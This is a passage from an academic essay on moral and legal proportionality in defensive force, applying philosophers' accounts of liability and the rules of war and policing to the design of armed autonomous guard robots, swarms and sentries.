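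It is less clear whether the excess should count as heavily as harm to a bystander. Many people think it worse to punish an innocent person than to overpunish a guilty one by the same amount, and they may feel the same about defensive harm. McMahan is unsure, and it disturbs him that giving the excess less weight could make it easier to justify harming civilians. Many civilians bear some slight responsibility for their country's unjust war. If this makes them liable to a small harm, any harm beyond that would count for less than harm to a bystander.

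McMahan has since come to doubt that a combined justification can help when only killing will stop the attacker. *Liability, Proportionality, and the Number of Aggressors* considers someone who is barely responsible for a threat, such as a driver who through bad luck is about to hit a pedestrian. Suppose death counts as a harm of 100 and the driver is liable to 90. The remaining 10 need a lesser-evil justification. If the driver and the pedestrian would each lose fifty years of good life by dying, 10 units equal five years, and McMahan thinks it would be wrong to take five years from a bystander to save someone else's fifty. Even if the bystander's loss were a side effect, he would allow less than half a year, which equals 1 unit. Killing the driver is a means of saving the pedestrian, and harm used as a means is harder to justify than harm as a side effect. The driver would therefore have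 to be liable to more than 99 of the 100 units, leaving less than 1 for the lesser-evil justification to cover.

This argument depends mostly on the half-year figure, which McMahan defends only as plausible. Rodin notes that philosophers discussing runaway trolleys usually assume that one must save five lives to justify killing one person as a side effect. If that ratio also held for parts of a life, one could take up to ten years of a bystander's life to save fifty years of someone else's.

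### What sets the limit

Philosophers have abandoned the simplest rule, which caps the harm to an attacker at the harm he threatens, for reasons Quong (2013) explains in *Proportionality in Defensive Harm*. Many people think a victim may kill, if she has to, to avoid violent rape or paralysis in all four limbs, even though these harms are less than death. Under the rule, it also makes no difference how the harm comes about. Suppose Albert is about to dislodge rocks that will break Betty's leg, either because he is lost in thought and missed a warning sign, or on purpose because she refused to go on a date with him. The injury is the same, but it seems permissible for a passer-by to do Albert more harm to stop the deliberate attack.

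If liability settles who should bear an unavoidable harm, as McMahan holds, the difference may lie in responsibility, because fairness favours placing the harm on whoever is more responsible for the situation. According to Rodin, McMahan also thinks that a defender may have to use less force, or accept more risk, against an attacker with a partial excuse. McMahan sets out a formula that Saba Bazargan developed from a related idea. It multiplies the harm threatened by the attacker's percentage of responsibility, and then by the ratio of the harm a fully culpable attacker may suffer to the harm he threatens. If death counts as 100 units and the ratio is ten, someone 5 percent responsible for a threat of death would be liable to 50 units of harm, which is not enough to permit killing him, since that would require him to be at least 10 percent responsible.

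Quong argues that responsibility alone cannot explain even why it is wrong to kill an attacker to save a finger. The attacker may know that his victim can save her finger only by killing him. He is then fully responsible for forcing her to choose between her finger and his life, and a principle that assigns harm based only on responsibility would permit her to kill him.

A more modest principle would set the limit for fully responsible attackers differently and lower it for attackers with an excuse. In Quong's test case, Albert is about to break Betty's arm, a harm of 30, and she can stop him only by inflicting 90. Suppose 90 is exactly the limit for a fully responsible attacker, but Albert is acting under duress and is liable to only 80. Betty must apparently accept a broken arm to spare him an excess of 10. McMahan can avoid this result by covering the 10 with a combined justification.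 He has also suggested that when nobody can divide a harm, putting all of it on the more responsible person comes closest to a fair division, though the other person may then owe compensation for the excess. Quong does not see how Betty could owe Albert compensation for a harm to which he was liable. He also asks why Albert's duress should lower the limit if Betty's, as the victim of an attack, does not raise it.

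On Quong's own account, the limit depends on how stringent a right the attacker threatens to violate, meaning how hard it is to justify infringing that right. Stringency depends on how the right reflects the holder's moral status, how badly a violation would harm her, and how the violation would come about. Rights against intentional harm are usually more stringent than rights against accidental harm. An attacker must be responsible for the threat to be liable at all, but his degree of responsibility does not affect how much harm he is liable to. So if a mob boss forces a man to attack a shopkeeper, the man is liable to more harm than a reckless driver who is about to cause the same injuries, because the man's attack is intentional.

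Uniacke (2011), in *Proportionality and Self-Defense*, similarly argues that a victim is fending off a wrong as well as a harm. She defends a standard of comparable seriousness instead of equal harm. Quong draws on her work to explain why the limit should exceed the harm the attacker threatens. Albert would both harm and wrong Betty, while Betty would only harm him, so an equal harm from her would be less serious. Quong doubts that anyone can say precisely how much higher the limit should be.

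Steinhoff (2016), in *Quong on Proportionality in Self-defense and the “Stringency Principle”*, asks what argument justifies such a strict limit. Quong hopes his readers will agree that an attacker who is going to break someone's finger is not liable to death. Steinhoff's demand is fair, though every account of the limit relies on judgements about cases at some point, and few such judgements are as widely shared as this one. Wrongly building the limit into a machine is also a much less serious mistake than wrongly leaving it out, because the first leaves someone with a broken finger and the second kills someone who was not liable to death.

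Steinhoff mainly targets a later version of the principle, which sets the limit equal to the stringency of the right. As Steinhoff reads it, stringency is the amount of harm one would have to avert from somebody else to justify infringing that right. Combined with the five-to-one trolley ratio, this would make an unintentional killer liable to five times the harm he threatens, a weight of one fifth. The multiple would be higher for an intentional killer. In the guard-robot example, changing the weight from one quarter to one fifth reversed the verdict between lethal fire and the barrier, so the choice of theory could decide whether the intruder lives. Steinhoff offers a counterexample to the principle and objects that Quong gives no argument for measuring stringency only this way.

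### Grave but unlikely threats

Quong assumes that everyone knows what will happen, but a machine's designers can't assume this. In an example from Rodin, A forces D to play Russian roulette with a gun that has a bullet in one of its ten chambers. It seems permissible to kill A to stop the game. But if a death counts as 100, stopping the game averts an expected harm of 10, while A's death counts as 25 even at a quarter of its full weight. A machine that multiplied harms by probabilities would therefore let the game continue. With expected harm as its input and a multiplier of ten, Bazargan's formula would barely permit killing A, and would forbid it if the gun had twenty chambers.

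Scaling the permitted harm by probability seems right for property. Suppose your faulty watering system is certain to do $100 of damage to my carpet, and I may do $100 of damage to the system to stop it. If the carpet had only a 10 percent chance of getting wet, I could justify less damage to the system. Rodin argues that threats to life differ because compensation is impossible. People who defend themselves have to act quickly, tend to favour their own interests and often lack information, so there is good reason to let a court settle an uncertain claim later. But a court cannot compensate the dead. When a life is at stake, he therefore requires only that probability and responsibility each pass a threshold, which can be barely above zero, and does not scale the permitted harm to either.

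Such a low threshold works only if the person is doing something wrong, because every driver imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians. Rodin thinks a careful driver whose brakes fail is not liable to death, because imposing that risk was not wrong, but McMahan thinks the driver is liable.

Designers also should not apply the threshold to doubts about who is attacking. In the roulette case, A is certainly doing wrong, and only the position of the bullet is uncertain. If image-recognition software gives a 10 percent probability that someone is holding a pistol, there is a 90 percent chance that he has done nothing to make himself liable. Software that reports a "threat probability" of 10 percent in both cases omits the most important difference between them, which is whether the person's liability is in doubt.

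### What a machine could find out

Rodin identifies fourteen factors that affect how much harm a person is liable to, eight about the attacker and six about the defender. He does not discuss machines, but the factors can be grouped by how a machine might get information about them.

| How a machine could obtain it | Factors about the attacker | Factors about the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Partly, from sensors at the time | Size of the threatened harm; its probability; closeness in time and cause; whether it comes from acting or from letting something happen | None |
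| Mostly, from tests and design records | None | Size of the defensive harm; its chance of working; whether it comes from acting or from letting something happen; duties of care to the person protected |
| Hardly at all | Responsibility; justification; intention; aggravating circumstances, such as a duty of care to the victim | Intention; responsibility for the threat |

A camera or radar can measure how far away someone is, how fast he is approaching and perhaps what he is carrying, which gives a rough idea of how much harm is coming and how soon. Tests can show how badly a projectile injures people and how often it stops them. Designers know whom a robot has a duty to protect, and whether an option inflicts harm or merely allows it. Rodin thinks this last distinction matters, because it is easier to justify stepping aside and letting an attacker run over a precipice than shooting him.

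In Rodin's account, a person is liable to harm only if he has some responsibility for the threat and the threat infringes someone's rights. If either condition fails, he is liable to none, however large or imminent the threatened harm. Sensors can hardly detect either condition. A man running at a warehouse door with an axe may be a robber or a firefighter who has seen smoke. The robot can measure his speed and the size of the axe, but these measurements don't distinguish the two cases.

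Facts about the defender can be just as hard to detect. Suppose a warehouse owner deliberately provokes a mentally ill man into attacking so that the robot will shoot him. On Rodin's account the man may not be liable to that harm, but the robot's sensors would register an ordinary attack. Rodin also thinks liability can depend on the defender's intention. He describes a gangster who murders a rival in a bar without knowing that the rival was about to shoot an innocent man. Rodin thinks the rival was not liable to be shot by the gangster, but would have been liable to be shot by someone defending the innocent man. Intention is even harder to apply to a machine, which has no intentions of the ordinary kind, so this factor presumably depends on why people deployed it.

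The missing information matters less when life is at stake, on Rodin's account, because he then treats responsibility as a threshold. He would permit killing either an insane attacker or an assassin acting under duress, so a machine that could not distinguish them from ordinary murderers would still correctly classify them as liable. Rodin also thinks that liability usually falls on the person closest to the threat. If a health minister's fraud leads a hospital to release a dangerous psychopath, a victim may kill the psychopath to save herself but may not kill the minister, even though the minister is more to blame. Sensors that detect only the nearest attacker would therefore tend to detect the person Rodin considers liable, but they cannot show whether the attacker has a justification.

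Quong's account ignores degrees of responsibility, but this may not make it easier to program, because it gives great weight to whether the attacker intends the harm, and sensors measure neither responsibility nor intent.

### Many attackers at once

Rodin holds that if five or even fifty villains attacked one victim, each would still be liable to death. Each attacker's liability depends on a separate comparison with the victim, so the harms to different attackers are not added together. But the harms that one attacker threatens to several victims do add up, so killing him may be disproportionate if he is about to break one person's arm and proportionate if he is about to break enough people's arms.

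McMahan tests this view with a case in which a thousand people threaten an innocent person's life in rapid succession, and she can survive only by killing them all. If all of them are culpable, he suspects most people would accept her doing so. If each bears as little responsibility as the unlucky driver, he thinks she may kill one but finds it implausible that she may kill a thousand, or even a hundred. Separate comparisons cannot explain why the number matters, because each one gives the same result as the first.

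Rodin accounts for the number of attackers in lesser-evil reasoning rather than in liability. Lesser-evil reasoning adds up the harm to everyone but gives less weight to harm to people who are liable. In a case he takes from McMahan, 500 soldiers are wrongly holding ten innocent people prisoner. Rodin thinks each soldier is liable to be killed if that is necessary to free the prisoners, but that killing all 500 would be too great an evil.

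McMahan objects that this reasoning would protect a thousand murderers as well as a thousand unlucky drivers, because the murderers' blame has already been counted in making them liable. He also finds it incoherent that harms justified by liability could defeat their own justification. Rodin replies that liability removes only one objection to harming someone, namely that he has a right against it, and that other objections may remain. McMahan accepts that this reply works if liability is no more than the loss of a right. The charge of incoherence therefore depends on McMahan's own view that a person is liable to a harm only if it is also effective, necessary and narrowly proportionate.

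McMahan has changed his mind about how the number of aggressors affects proportionality. In *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War*, McMahan (2011) tried to explain how numbers could affect narrow proportionality. He later illustrated the idea with the Falklands War, in which British forces killed about 650 Argentine combatants to keep sovereignty over islands with 1,800 inhabitants. McMahan thought that if victory had required killing another 100,000, probably none of them would have been liable to death. In his later paper on the number of aggressors, he treats narrow proportionality as a limit on harm to one individual and adds a separate constraint, "proportionality in the aggregate", which compares all the harm an act inflicts with the harm it prevents, taking account of each person's responsibility.

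Tomlin (2020), in *Distributive Justice for Aggressors*, observes that McMahan can say little in favour of this constraint except that it gives the right answers, and sketches a possible explanation. Suppose two people attack at once, and stopping either will make the other give up. One is liable to up to 200 units of harm, and stopping him takes 21. The other is liable to at most 20, and stopping him takes all 20. Tomlin would inflict the 21 units, because they leave the first attacker far below his limit. If harm counts for more as it nears a person's limit, this may explain McMahan's intuition about the thousand killers. A culpable killer is liable to much more than death, so death is well below his limit. For a barely responsible killer, death is close to the limit, so killing many of them adds up to a much greater evil.

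These accounts don't give a programmer a numerical limit, and the obvious ways to set one give bad results. If a death counts as 100 units of harm and a program adds up the harm to all attackers at one quarter weight, killing four murderers to save one person inflicts 100 weighted units and averts 100, so the program forbids killing a fifth. Hardly anyone would tell a victim to let five murderers kill her. If the program instead checks each attacker separately, it sets no limit on how many it may kill.

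Suppose a militia threatens the families of forty villagers and sends them with machetes against a guard post where one watchman is on duty. A robot guard that checks each attacker separately may find every shot permissible and fire forty times. A human guard might stop after the fifth, but the robot will stop only if its program includes a limit. To apply McMahan's or Rodin's view, the robot would have to estimate, before firing at all, how many people it will need to kill, including any whom other robots at the post are shooting. McMahan gives a further reason to estimate the total first: if the victim of the thousand killers has only 999 bullets, the last killer will kill her anyway, and everyone she has shot will have died without saving her. The robot would also need to determine that the villagers are acting under coercion, although a crowd of volunteers might look the same.

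Quong sees no upper limit to how many fully responsible attackers can be liable to death, though he allows that there may be impersonal reasons not to kill so many. Because duress does not reduce liability on his account, the coerced villagers would be as liable as volunteers making the same attack. McMahan, by contrast, accepts that an aggressor could assemble enough conscripts, perhaps including child soldiers, to make defence disproportionate. He compares this to using innocent people as shields, which can already make defence disproportionate. A limit written into software would make the tactic easier, since an enemy who discovered the number could send more people than it allows.

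### Force to protect the machine

In all these cases, someone's life or body is in danger. Sometimes only the machine will be under attack, as when someone takes a crowbar to a patrol robot in an empty yard. A police officer attacked this way could cite the danger to her own life, but a robot has no life to lose. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, lists this among the advantages that supporters of autonomous weapons claim for them: robots need not protect themselves, so they can take more risks or gather more information before using deadly force. But robots have this advantage only if people program them to accept those risks, and the owner of an expensive robot may prefer not to.

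Rodin's treatment of property suggests that very little force could be proportionate. Someone who wrongly threatens to cause $1,000 of damage is liable to $1,000 of harm, or to $500 if the damage is only 50 percent likely. The owner can also wait and claim compensation. Rodin's reasons for waiting seem especially strong here, because the robot has almost no information about the attacker's responsibility and the owner can later produce a repair bill. Rodin does not convert dollars into injuries, but a repair bill seems unlikely to justify more than minor harm to a person, such as a loud alarm, a splash of dye or brief confinement behind a locked gate. A shock that might stop someone's heart would be far out of proportion.

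People have sometimes set the limit higher. Many German scholars and judges of the Weimar period thought it justifiable to shoot a thief to save an apple. But even someone who agreed that an owner who is present may do this might hesitate to let a machine do so while its owner is asleep at home.

A better argument for using force is that losing the machine may expose people to harm. On Rodin's account, a benefit of defensive harm affects a person's liability only if the benefit is averting a harm for which that person is responsible. Suppose a robot is a watchman's only protection against a gang, and one member attacks it with a crowbar so that the others can get in and kill the watchman. That attacker shares responsibility for the threat to the watchman, so the watchman's life counts in deciding how much force is proportionate. Now suppose instead that a bored teenager wrecks the robot,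 and an hour later an unconnected burglar breaks in and attacks the watchman. The teenager has left the watchman just as exposed, but he is hardly responsible for the burglar's attack, which is also remote from his act in time and cause, so shooting the teenager to save the robot would be disproportionate.

The argument also depends on whether people would be in danger without the robot. If a bolt closes automatically when the robot stops working, or a second robot can take over, destroying the first may endanger nobody. Designers can add such backups so that the robot seldom needs to use force to protect itself. They should not write a rule treating every attack on the robot as an attack on the people it guards, because the robot would then respond to vandalism as if it were attempted murder.

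Soldiers who try to disable an uncrewed vehicle are in a different legal position. McMahan knows of nothing in the law of war that forbids an attack because it would do too much harm to enemy combatants, as long as it brings some military advantage. He thinks morality does limit such harm. In one of his examples, an army wants to capture a fairly unimportant facility intact, and can do so only by releasing a gas that will kill the soldiers inside after a week of agony. He argues that even if the soldiers are liable to be killed, they may not be liable to be killed so painfully for so small a gain.

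## What the law requires in war and in policing

The law would forbid the gas in McMahan's example, but only because treaties ban chemical weapons whatever the purpose. When commanders must weigh harm against gain, they need only count harm to civilians. Police officers work under human rights law, which also protects the person they use force against. The same shot can therefore be lawful on a battlefield and unlawful at a police checkpoint, so the makers of an armed machine must know which body of law will govern it before they can specify what it must compare.

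### Excessive harm to civilians

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits attacks that can be expected to cause incidental harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Incidental harm means death or injury to civilians, or damage to civilian objects such as homes, from an attack aimed at a military target. The United States and Israel are among the states that have not joined the Protocol, but the ICRC lists this rule as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

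The ICRC understands "concrete and direct" to mean that the advantage must be substantial and fairly close, which excludes speculative gains. But it holds that attackers must count indirect harm, however distant or delayed, if they could reasonably foresee it. If an army bombs a substation that powers both a radar and a hospital, it must count the patients who will die a week later when the hospital's generator runs out of fuel. Software that estimates only blast damage would not count those deaths.

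This legal test differs from wide proportionality because it counts military advantage rather than harm prevented. Destroying a tank may save a village from shelling, or it may only help an invader capture the village sooner. The Protocol applies equally to both sides, so the invader may count that gain just as the defender would. Morally, it is hard to see how progress in an unjust conquest could justify killing a bystander, so an attack can pass the legal test and still be morally disproportionate. A practical reason for leaving the justice of the war out of the test is that both sides usually believe they are in the right, and each would claim any extra permission the law gave to the side with the better cause.

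The Protocol contains no ratio or scale for deciding when harm is excessive, but some cases are clear. In 1993 shells hit a football match in Dobrinja, a suburb of Sarajevo, where soldiers were among about 200 spectators. In *Prosecutor v. Galić* (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the attack would have been unlawful even if the gunners had been aiming at the soldiers, because firing into a crowd with many children would clearly have been excessive.

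### The reasonable commander

For harder cases, the Galić judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers usually call this person the reasonable commander. The standard is evidence-relative, like Lazar's account of necessity, so a commander who had good reason to think a building was empty has not broken the rule if a family turns out to have been sheltering in it.

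The idea is older than the Protocol. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark as he retreated, because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. The destruction turned out to be unnecessary, since the troops did not come in the way he feared. An American tribunal at Nuremberg still acquitted him on that charge in 1948, because the destruction had seemed urgently necessary to him on the information he had.

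The imaginary judge is a commander, and a different judge might weigh the same attack differently. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same relative values to civilian lives and military advantage. It added that commanders with different training and national histories would disagree in close cases, a prediction that researchers have since tested by experiment. The committee still chose the commander's values as the standard, so designers know whose values to use but not what those values are.

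The criminal-law threshold for a disproportionate attack would be a poor limit to set for a machine. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, such an attack is a war crime only if the harm is "clearly" excessive in relation to the "overall" advantage. That wording protects commanders from prison when they misjudge a close case. A machine that stayed just below the threshold could keep making attacks that break the Protocol.

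A fixed number is also a doubtful way to handle uncertainty about the target. A programmer might allow a strike whenever the software is at least 95 percent confident that an object is military. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) deny that the law sets a particular threshold of certainty, and argue that such a threshold does not reflect how militaries choose targets. Ninety-five percent might be enough for a missile launcher that seems about to fire on a city, but too little for a parked lorry that will still be there tomorrow, when a drone could take a closer look. Lazar makes a similar case against a fixed threshold for a defender's chance of success.

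Lawyers disagree about whether a human has to do the weighing. The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Others read Article 57 of the Protocol as prescribing an analysis, which a future weapon might carry out as competently as a person. The article places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which most naturally means people. But planners already rely on tables of blast effects that they did not calculate. They could perhaps rely on a machine's estimate in the same way if they had good grounds to trust it where they meant to use it, but they would still have to decide whether those grounds were good enough.

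### Strike by strike or the attack as a whole

Commanders also need to know what counts as one attack. Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. The ICRC accepts that when strikes form a concerted operation, the wider attack can affect the value of each strike, but it insists that the attack must be a finite event with defined limits. Otherwise a commander could justify almost any number of civilian deaths by the advantage of winning the war.

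Whether strikes are judged separately or together can determine whether a swarm may attack at all. Suppose six radars cover a valley, and aircraft can cross it safely only when all six are out of action. Each strike on a radar is likely to kill two civilians. Judged alone, each of the first five strikes gains almost nothing, because at least one radar still covers the valley, so the two deaths are excessive. A swarm that judged each strike separately would therefore never begin, even if opening the valley were important enough to justify all twelve deaths.

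Judging the attack as a whole can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose, with another invented number, that opening the valley would justify at most eight deaths. The whole attack kills twelve, so it is disproportionate. But if the software compares the two deaths from each strike with the full value of an open valley, every strike passes, because it has counted the same advantage six times. The ICRC describes a method that can avoid this. In its example, an attacker uses loitering munitions against the radars of an air-defence system, assessing each strike separately but judging what that strike contributes in light of the whole attack. If the six strikes to open the valley contribute equally, each provides a sixth of the advantage, enough to justify about 1.3 deaths, so all six fail.

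A strike's contribution can also change during the attack. If the first two munitions miss and the swarm has no spares, the remaining munitions can no longer open the valley. Continuing the attack would kill eight civilians and achieve very little. McMahan's defender, who has 999 bullets and faces a thousand attackers, has the same difficulty, except that she can count her bullets beforehand.

Many uses of autonomous weapons have no larger aim that connects the strikes. If a weapon spends a day attacking any tanks it finds, the ICRC would have the user assess the military advantage of each possible strike separately, before knowing which tanks the weapon will find.

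### Precautions and the choice between targets

Proportionate harm to civilians can still be unlawful. The report of an ICRC expert meeting on proportionality explains that incidental harm is lawful only if the attacker has also taken all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise it. Article 57(2) of the Protocol lists these precautions. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimise incidental harm, and must not launch an attack if they expect excessive harm. Commanders must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm will be excessive. They must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit.

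The duty to minimise harm is a necessity rule that protects only civilians. Suppose an army can bomb a fuel depot at noon, when the strike will probably kill five civilians in the street outside, or at three in the morning, when the street is empty. Five deaths might not be excessive for an important depot, but the army still has to wait if the night attack would work as well and the delay would cause no serious disadvantage.

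What the Protocol requires depends on the word "feasible", which the ICRC defines as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of both humanitarian and military considerations. A precaution that would ruin the attack is therefore not feasible, but the definition gives no rule for weighing a small loss of effectiveness against a large reduction in civilian harm. Lazar's test at least requires comparing the two directly. Under the Protocol, a lawyer has to make that comparison as part of judging what is practicable.

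Risk to the attacker's own forces is an important part of that judgment. A pilot can often identify people on the ground better by flying low, where enemy guns can reach the aircraft. One could count the pilot's safety as a military advantage and weigh it directly against civilian deaths, or treat it as a reason why flying low is not feasible. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of the law on cyber operations, discusses one case in which most of its experts took the second approach. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot to protect, so flying low will more often be feasible. The aircraft may be scarce and expensive, which is also a military consideration, but a much weaker one than a pilot's life.

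The ICRC adds that attackers cannot use a weapon's autonomy as an excuse for failing to take precautions. If a system fires too fast for anyone to intervene, or makes it impossible to warn civilians, the attacker must consider whether another weapon would have allowed these precautions, and may have to use it instead. Because attackers must cancel an attack when circumstances change, a built-in safeguard, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off after an hour, is not enough by itself, and neither are a commander's advance instructions. If the fuel depot's street fills with people at three in the morning because a nearby building is on fire, an instruction to attack at night no longer protects civilians.

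Under Article 57(3), an attacker who can choose between several military objectives that offer "a similar military advantage" must select the one likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose an army wants to stop trains from reaching the front. It can bomb a station, with ten expected civilian deaths, or cut the line in open country, with none. If both would stop the trains for about a week, the army must cut the line.

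The word "similar" raises a problem also found in the philosophers' debate about necessity. If cutting the line would stop the trains for only four days, the advantages may no longer be similar, in which case Article 57(3) would not apply. The station attack must still satisfy the rule on excessive harm, but that rule compares the ten deaths with the full week's delay, whereas Lazar's pairwise test would compare them with only the three extra days. A program that follows Article 57(3) literally therefore needs a cut-off for "similar".

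### Enemy soldiers

None of these comparisons includes dead or injured enemy soldiers. Article 51(5)(b) covers only harm to civilians and civilian objects, so an attack that kills 300 soldiers for a slight advantage is not disproportionate in law. What a particular soldier has done generally does not matter either. An army cook and a reluctant conscript are lawful targets, even when asleep, because they belong to the armed forces. The law of war therefore has almost no counterpart to narrow proportionality.

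Some rules do protect combatants. Article 41 prohibits attacking anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they are in enemy hands, have clearly expressed an intention to surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. Article 40 prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks that swarms of anti-personnel weapons could violate Article 40 if they cannot recognise people who are surrendering or helpless, since they might keep attacking until nobody is left.

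Article 35(2) also bans weapons and methods that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Legal writers often call this a rule of proportionality, but McMahan argues that it is a rule of necessity. In his example, a soldier fighting for an unjust cause is about to launch a weapon that will kill a thousand soldiers on the other side. They can stop him with either of two equally effective weapons. One causes an injury from which he will soon recover, and the other causes lifelong pain. Lifelong pain for one man is not excessive in relation to a thousand lives, but it is unnecessary when the other weapon would work as well. A machine that checked only for disproportionate harm would allow the crueller weapon. States apply this rule mainly when they choose weapons or carry out the legal review of new ones that Article 36 requires.

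Lawyers disagree about whether harm to wounded soldiers near a target counts in judging proportionality. Suppose a bomb aimed at a field gun will also kill injured men in a dugout beside it. Nobody may attack these men directly, but they are not civilians, so the wording of Article 51(5)(b) leaves them out. Some lawyers would count them anyway, because it seems strange to protect the wounded from deliberate attack and then give their deaths no weight as a side effect. A designer who follows only the wording would have the system count their deaths as zero.

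For a weapon that attacks only soldiers in a place without civilians, the law mostly requires correct classification. The designers need a system that can tell a fighting soldier from one who is surrendering or wounded, but they do not need to decide whether a conscript's life counts for a quarter or a half of its full weight.

### Absolute necessity in policing

A police officer may not shoot someone merely for belonging to a particular group. The most widely cited standards are the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN congress on crime adopted in Havana in 1990. They are not a treaty, but courts use them to interpret human rights treaties.

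The Basic Principles contain all the constraints that philosophers discuss. Officers must try non-violent means first as far as possible, and may use force only if other means are ineffective or hold no promise of success. They must minimise injury and act in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and the aim. The limits on firearms are stricter. An officer may fire at a person only when less extreme means are insufficient, and only to deal with an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest someone who poses such a danger or stop him from escaping. Intentional killing is permissible only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The police must therefore let a burglar drive off with a load of copper if they can stop him only by killing him.

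The Basic Principles also affect which options are available, because they call on governments to give officers a range of weapons, including non-lethal ones, as well as shields, helmets and other protection that reduces the need to use weapons. If a government gave a police robot only a rifle, it could hardly defend a killing on the grounds that the robot had no alternative.

In Europe, the binding rule is Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It permits potentially lethal force only when it is no more than "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, make a lawful arrest, prevent an escape or put down a riot. The European Court of Human Rights interprets this as a stricter test than the necessity the Convention requires for other measures, such as limits on free speech. The force must also be strictly proportionate to the aim, and the court examines how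 the operation was planned and controlled as well as the shooting itself.

### When the planning is at fault

The planning of the operation was decisive in the Court's 1995 decision in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*. In March 1988, soldiers from Britain's Special Air Service (SAS) shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had parked a car bomb, that any of them could set it off by pressing a button, and that they would probably do so if challenged. When the suspects moved their hands suddenly, the soldiers thought they were reaching for the button and fired. They shot to kill, and hit one man sixteen times. None of the three was armed or had a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car.

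In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the soldiers' rules allowed them to open fire only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was endangering life or about to do so, and "if there is no other way to prevent this". The Court thought these rules carefully reflected the substance of the Convention's standard. It also accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot, so their actions did not in themselves violate Article 2.

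By ten votes to nine, the Court held that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life through its control and organisation of the operation. The authorities knew the suspects' names, had their photographs and had an arrest team near the border, yet they let all three into Gibraltar. A soldier who was not an expert in explosives or radio looked at the car from outside, thought the aerial was out of place and reported a suspected bomb. He meant little more than that he could not rule one out, but the other soldiers were told that there definitely was a bomb. The authorities had also made too little allowance for other possibilities, such as that the three had come only to scout the area, since nobody expected the bombing until two days later. The Court found that presenting guesses to the soldiers as certainties had made lethal force "almost unavoidable".

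The nine dissenting judges agreed with the majority about the soldiers but accused it of judging the planning with hindsight. The accusation had some merit, because the authorities had only fragments of intelligence about people who really were preparing a bombing, and police later found the explosives in Spain. But the criticism of the briefing does not depend on hindsight. The authorities could have known at the time that the report about the car was uncertain, and could have told the soldiers.

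In the terms used for the guard robot, the specification was sound and the soldiers followed it, but the inputs were false. A proof that the soldiers would always obey their rules of engagement would not have saved the three suspects. The case also shows that after a machine kills someone, a court might have to examine the people who designed it, supplied its information and sent it out, because a robot has no honest belief that could justify its action.

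The Court required particular care with information because the soldiers' training made their response automatic. Once they opened fire, they would continue until the suspect was dead. A machine's response is even more automatic. If image-recognition software labels a person "armed" with only 60 percent confidence, and the controller fires whenever it receives that label, the designers have repeated the mistake about the car. To avoid it, they would have to pass the uncertainty on to the controller and give it a useful alternative when confidence is low, such as closing a door or calling a guard.

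### Sentries and closed zones

The legal tests diverge most sharply for a machine that guards a fence or a border, because soldiers and police both do this work.

| Rule | Whose harm counts | Compared with what | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive harm, Article 51(5)(b) | Civilians and civilian objects | Expected military advantage | Those who plan or decide on the attack, by the standard of a reasonable commander |
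| Precautions, Article 57(2) | Civilians and civilian objects | Harm from other feasible ways of attacking | The same people, up to and during the attack |
| Choice of target, Article 57(3) | Civilians and civilian objects | Harm from attacking a target of similar value | The same people |
| Unnecessary suffering, Article 35(2) | Combatants | Suffering from other weapons that would work as well | Mainly states, when they choose weapons |
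| Policing standards | Everyone, including the suspect | The threat, and less harmful ways of stopping it | Officers and planners, with strict review by courts |

A state cannot choose the more permissive rules for hostilities just by calling its sentry a military weapon. Brehm (2017) argues in *Defending the Boundary* that even during a war, policing rules govern a machine's use of force unless people activated it to conduct hostilities against the other side. If the state controls the area well enough to adjust the force to each person, it must do so, whatever its purpose in activating the machine.

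Supporters of autonomous sentries often argue that a machine guarding a closed zone need not judge whether force against each person is necessary. Fences and signs keep everyone else out, they say, so it can treat anyone who enters as an enemy. Brehm compares this with the argument of a former commander of East Germany's border troops, who defended the mines and tripwire devices along the border with West Germany. He pointed to the high fences and warning signs, and said that people who tried to cross knew the danger. In a related case, the European Court of Human Rights condemned the border regime. It objected to the automatic and indiscriminate effect of the devices and to the blanket order to stop people from crossing at all costs, which left no room to consider whether killing a particular person was necessary.

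The Court did not rule out every automatic weapon. In a Turkish case that Brehm discusses, soldiers had laid mines around their station, and a boy, Erkan Erol, lost a leg when he followed his sheep into the minefield. The Court accepted that the mines were there to protect the soldiers. It found a violation because the fence and signs were clearly not enough to keep children out of land where the village grazed its animals. Brehm infers that a state using such a weapon must effectively keep out everyone who could trigger it but whom the state may not lawfully kill.

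Better sensors would not remove the difficulty entirely. Suppose an automated sentry could recognise convicted violent criminals without error, and its makers programmed it to shoot any who fled from a prison. Brehm argues that this would still be unlawful, because the particular circumstances at the time must justify lethal force. The person must pose an imminent threat of death or serious injury, even if holding fire means that he escapes. Belonging to a category such as "escaped prisoner" does not establish such a threat. In cases from the buffer zone that divides Cyprus, ignoring a warning was not enough to justify lethal force either.

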